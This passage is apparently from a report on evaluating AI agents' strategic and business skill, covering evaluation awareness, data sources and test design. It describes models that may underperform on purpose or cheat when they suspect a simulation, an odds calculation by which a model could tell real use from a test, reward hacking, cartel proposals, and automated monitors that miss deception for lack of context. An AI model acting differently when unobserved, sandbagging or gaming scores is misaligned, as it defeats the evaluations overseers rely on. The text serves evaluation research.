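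A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the results of strategic trials. The model might bargain badly on purpose to appear harmless, or it might cheat more freely than it would in a real shop, as when Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because the customer was simulated. Andon Labs' instructions hint at a test by telling the agent that its performance "will be evaluated after a year", though a human manager might be told the same.

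A defender of visibility has a good answer here, which is that ordinary use isn't a test. Whatever models do in real businesses is their real behaviour, including anything they do because they mistake the business for a simulation. But somebody still has to look, and a model could in principle wait until it was sure. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* argues that the greater worry is a model that recognises real use, because it sees something that no test would contain. In terms of odds,

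odds of real use after = odds before · (chance of the observation in real use / chance of it in a test)

Suppose a model puts the chance of real use at only 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. It then sees something that appears in one real setting in 100 but only one test in a million, perhaps a payment too large for any tester to make. The odds rise by a factor of 10,000, to about 101 to 1, and the model can be 99% sure that the situation is real. It could have behaved perfectly in every earlier test without recognizing any of them as a test. The vending and bargaining trials contain no known case of this, but they are not designed to find one.

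#### Making the test more lifelike

Researchers can check whether a model shows less skill because it suspects a test by keeping the task the same and making the setting more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, did this for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. They gave an automated auditor instructions, tools and code from real deployments. Their measure of realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models hacked at about the same rate. If a bargaining agent's low share of the surplus also stayed about the same in a more realistic setting, suspicion would be a poor explanation for it.

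Andon Labs' digital clones of its real businesses serve a similar purpose, since the agent keeps its whole history. Petersson says that models show much less simulation awareness in these copies, especially in the first few turns. In one test, the company recreated the moment when a listener asked one of its AI-run radio stations for a song associated with Nazi marches, and ran it 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. The request tests judgement more than strategy, but the same method could show how often an agent accepts forged board minutes like those that undid the newsroom shop.

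OpenAI's deployment simulation replays real conversations with a new model. According to the company, the method covers risks that occur above a certain rate in current use, and traditional tests are better for severe but rare ones. If an agent proposed a cartel in one conversation out of 100,000, a replay of ordinary traffic would probably miss it.

### Who produces the evidence

Andon Labs, a small company, has run most of the business trials. It designed the vending simulations, operates most of the real shops and wrote many of the accounts of both. Epoch AI also publishes results for Vending-Bench 2, but it takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so they are not an independent measurement.

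Andon Labs also works with the laboratories whose models it ranks. It built the hardware and software for Anthropic's shop, and *Autonomous Organizations*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with its founders, describes machines at both Anthropic and xAI. The company sells a related platform, Pion, so it stands to gain if businesses come to trust agents.

There is no sign that these ties have distorted the scores. Andon Labs published Opus 4.8's failures and Opus 5's cartels, neither of which flatters Anthropic. When Opus 4.8 did badly, the team first suspected its own benchmark. Selective reporting is a more likely problem than bias, because cartels and bankruptcies attract more readers than routine restocking.

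Outsiders can't easily check for strategic skill. The simulation isn't open source, and the conversations in Andon Labs' safety report are anonymised excerpts. The company's own view is also incomplete, because its automated monitors read short, overlapping stretches of each agent's record and often lack the context to judge whether the agent is telling the truth.

The customers are also unusual. At most of the offices where Andon Labs placed its machines, people tried to trick the agents several times a day, and the company accepts that this may make the trials less realistic. Petersson told PYMNTS that human customers were the biggest reason the real shop did worse than the simulated one (*AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*). An agent that looks incompetent when AI researchers are hunting for its weaknesses might do reasonably well with ordinary customers,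 such as those at a railway station.

A wider range of research groups has studied bargaining, using thousands of negotiations with known payoffs. But those groups have rarely repeated a trial on several generations of models, so the case that strategic skill is rising steadily depends heavily on the vending simulations, which have had the fewest independent checks.

### What a better series would hold fixed

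To track strategic skill, a test series would need to give every new model the same task, with the same suppliers, rivals and tricks. The organisers would have to keep the details private, since Fable 5.2 recognised features of the simulation from a published paper. When they had to change the task, they could also run several older models on the new version to link its scores to the earlier ones.

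The scaffold is harder to settle, because a fixed one makes models comparable but may suit older models and hide what newer ones can do. One solution is to publish two results for each model, one with the fixed scaffold and one after an outside team has spent a set number of hours improving it. If the gap widened over the years, the standard test would be increasingly understating what models can do.

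Instructions should also stay fixed, ideally in several versions. One could ask only for profit, another could ask for profit but forbid lying and price-fixing, and a third could leave the agent's goals as vague as many real employers would. Comparing the results would show how much of any change comes from skill and how much from willingness.

Effort settings affect conduct as well as earnings. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models exploited loopholes slightly more often when they reasoned more, though the effect differed substantially between models. Companies define "high" and "max" differently, so it would be fairer to compare models under the same token or dollar limit than at settings with the same name. Each model should also be tested at several levels because, as Opus 4.8 showed, the best setting for one may be a poor one for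 another.

Five runs per model are too few to reliably detect small gaps between models' final balances. If a model's final balance typically varies by $2,000 from run to run, then by the formula used for the wholesaler's losses, five runs per model can reliably detect only gaps of about $3,500 or more. Detecting a $1,000 gap takes 63 runs of each model, which would cost about $6,600 for GPT-6 Sol and $51,000 for GPT-6 Astra at the fees reported for September 2026.

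People should play the same game through the same interface, and some of them should be experienced shopkeepers. The beginner who tried the first Vending-Bench took five hours to play 67 days. At that pace a full year would take about 27 hours, so ten shopkeepers could provide a proper baseline in about 270 hours of paid work in total.
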